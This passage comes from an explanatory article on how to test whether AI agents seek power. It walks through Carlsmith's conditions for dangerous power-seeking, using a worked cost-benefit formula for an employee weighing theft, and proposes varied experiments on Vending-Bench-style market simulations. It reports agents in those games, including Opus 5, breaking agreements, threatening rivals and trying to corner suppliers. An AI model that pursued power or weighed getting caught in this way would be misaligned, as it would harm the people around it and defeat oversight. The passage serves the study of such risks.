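The researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life, but that nobody has yet established that current models can.

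### What a convincing test would need

In 2025, Carlsmith set out three groups of conditions for an AI system to seek power in a dangerous way. The first is agency, which requires the system to make plans and act on them, stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider plans that involve gaining power. The second is motivation, which requires the system to care about some consequence of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if they would be very useful.

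The third is that seeking power must be the system's best choice overall. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. What she does depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live in hiding, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. One way to put these together is that she steals if

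pA − (1 − p)F − I > S,

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the money to her, F the harm from failure, I her dislike of what she would have to do, and S the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose A is 40, F is 30, I is 5 and S is 10. With an even chance, the left side is zero and she stays honest. She would steal if the chance were above 64 percent. But if her scruples were stronger and I were 35, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed.

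Carlsmith thinks developers will probably build systems that meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, because useful assistants need to plan and pursue outcomes. He is much less sure that these systems will meet the third. A system that could take over the world in many different ways would meet it more easily, because it would run little risk of failure and could probably find a way it found acceptable.

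Vending-Bench tests agency quite well. The models act over a whole year, and their recorded reasoning can show whether they chose a plan because it would give them control. Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses a similar criterion, counting a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to help it do so. InstrumentalEval can show that a model thinks of such plans, but not that it would carry them out.

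None of these tests varies the final goal enough. Researchers could tell one group of agents to earn money, another to keep customers happy and a third to sell as much water as possible, all in the same market and with no hint about rivals. If most of the agents tried to control their competitors' supplies, that would be evidence of convergence, whereas if only the first group did, it would suggest that the behavior comes from the goal of earning money.

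They could also vary how much time is left. An agent that wants a dependent customer only for the profit should stop trying to acquire one in the last week of December, when it couldn't earn back the cost. An agent that kept trying might want control for its own sake, or it might just be imitating ruthless businesspeople in its training data.

Experiments should also vary the consequences of failure. In the games with Opus 5, the agents could complain to management about one another, but management never acted. An agent caught breaking an agreement or threatening a rival therefore had little to fear except its rivals. Letting management fine or close a machine, and varying how often it catches offenders, would show whether the agents weigh risks as the employee does.
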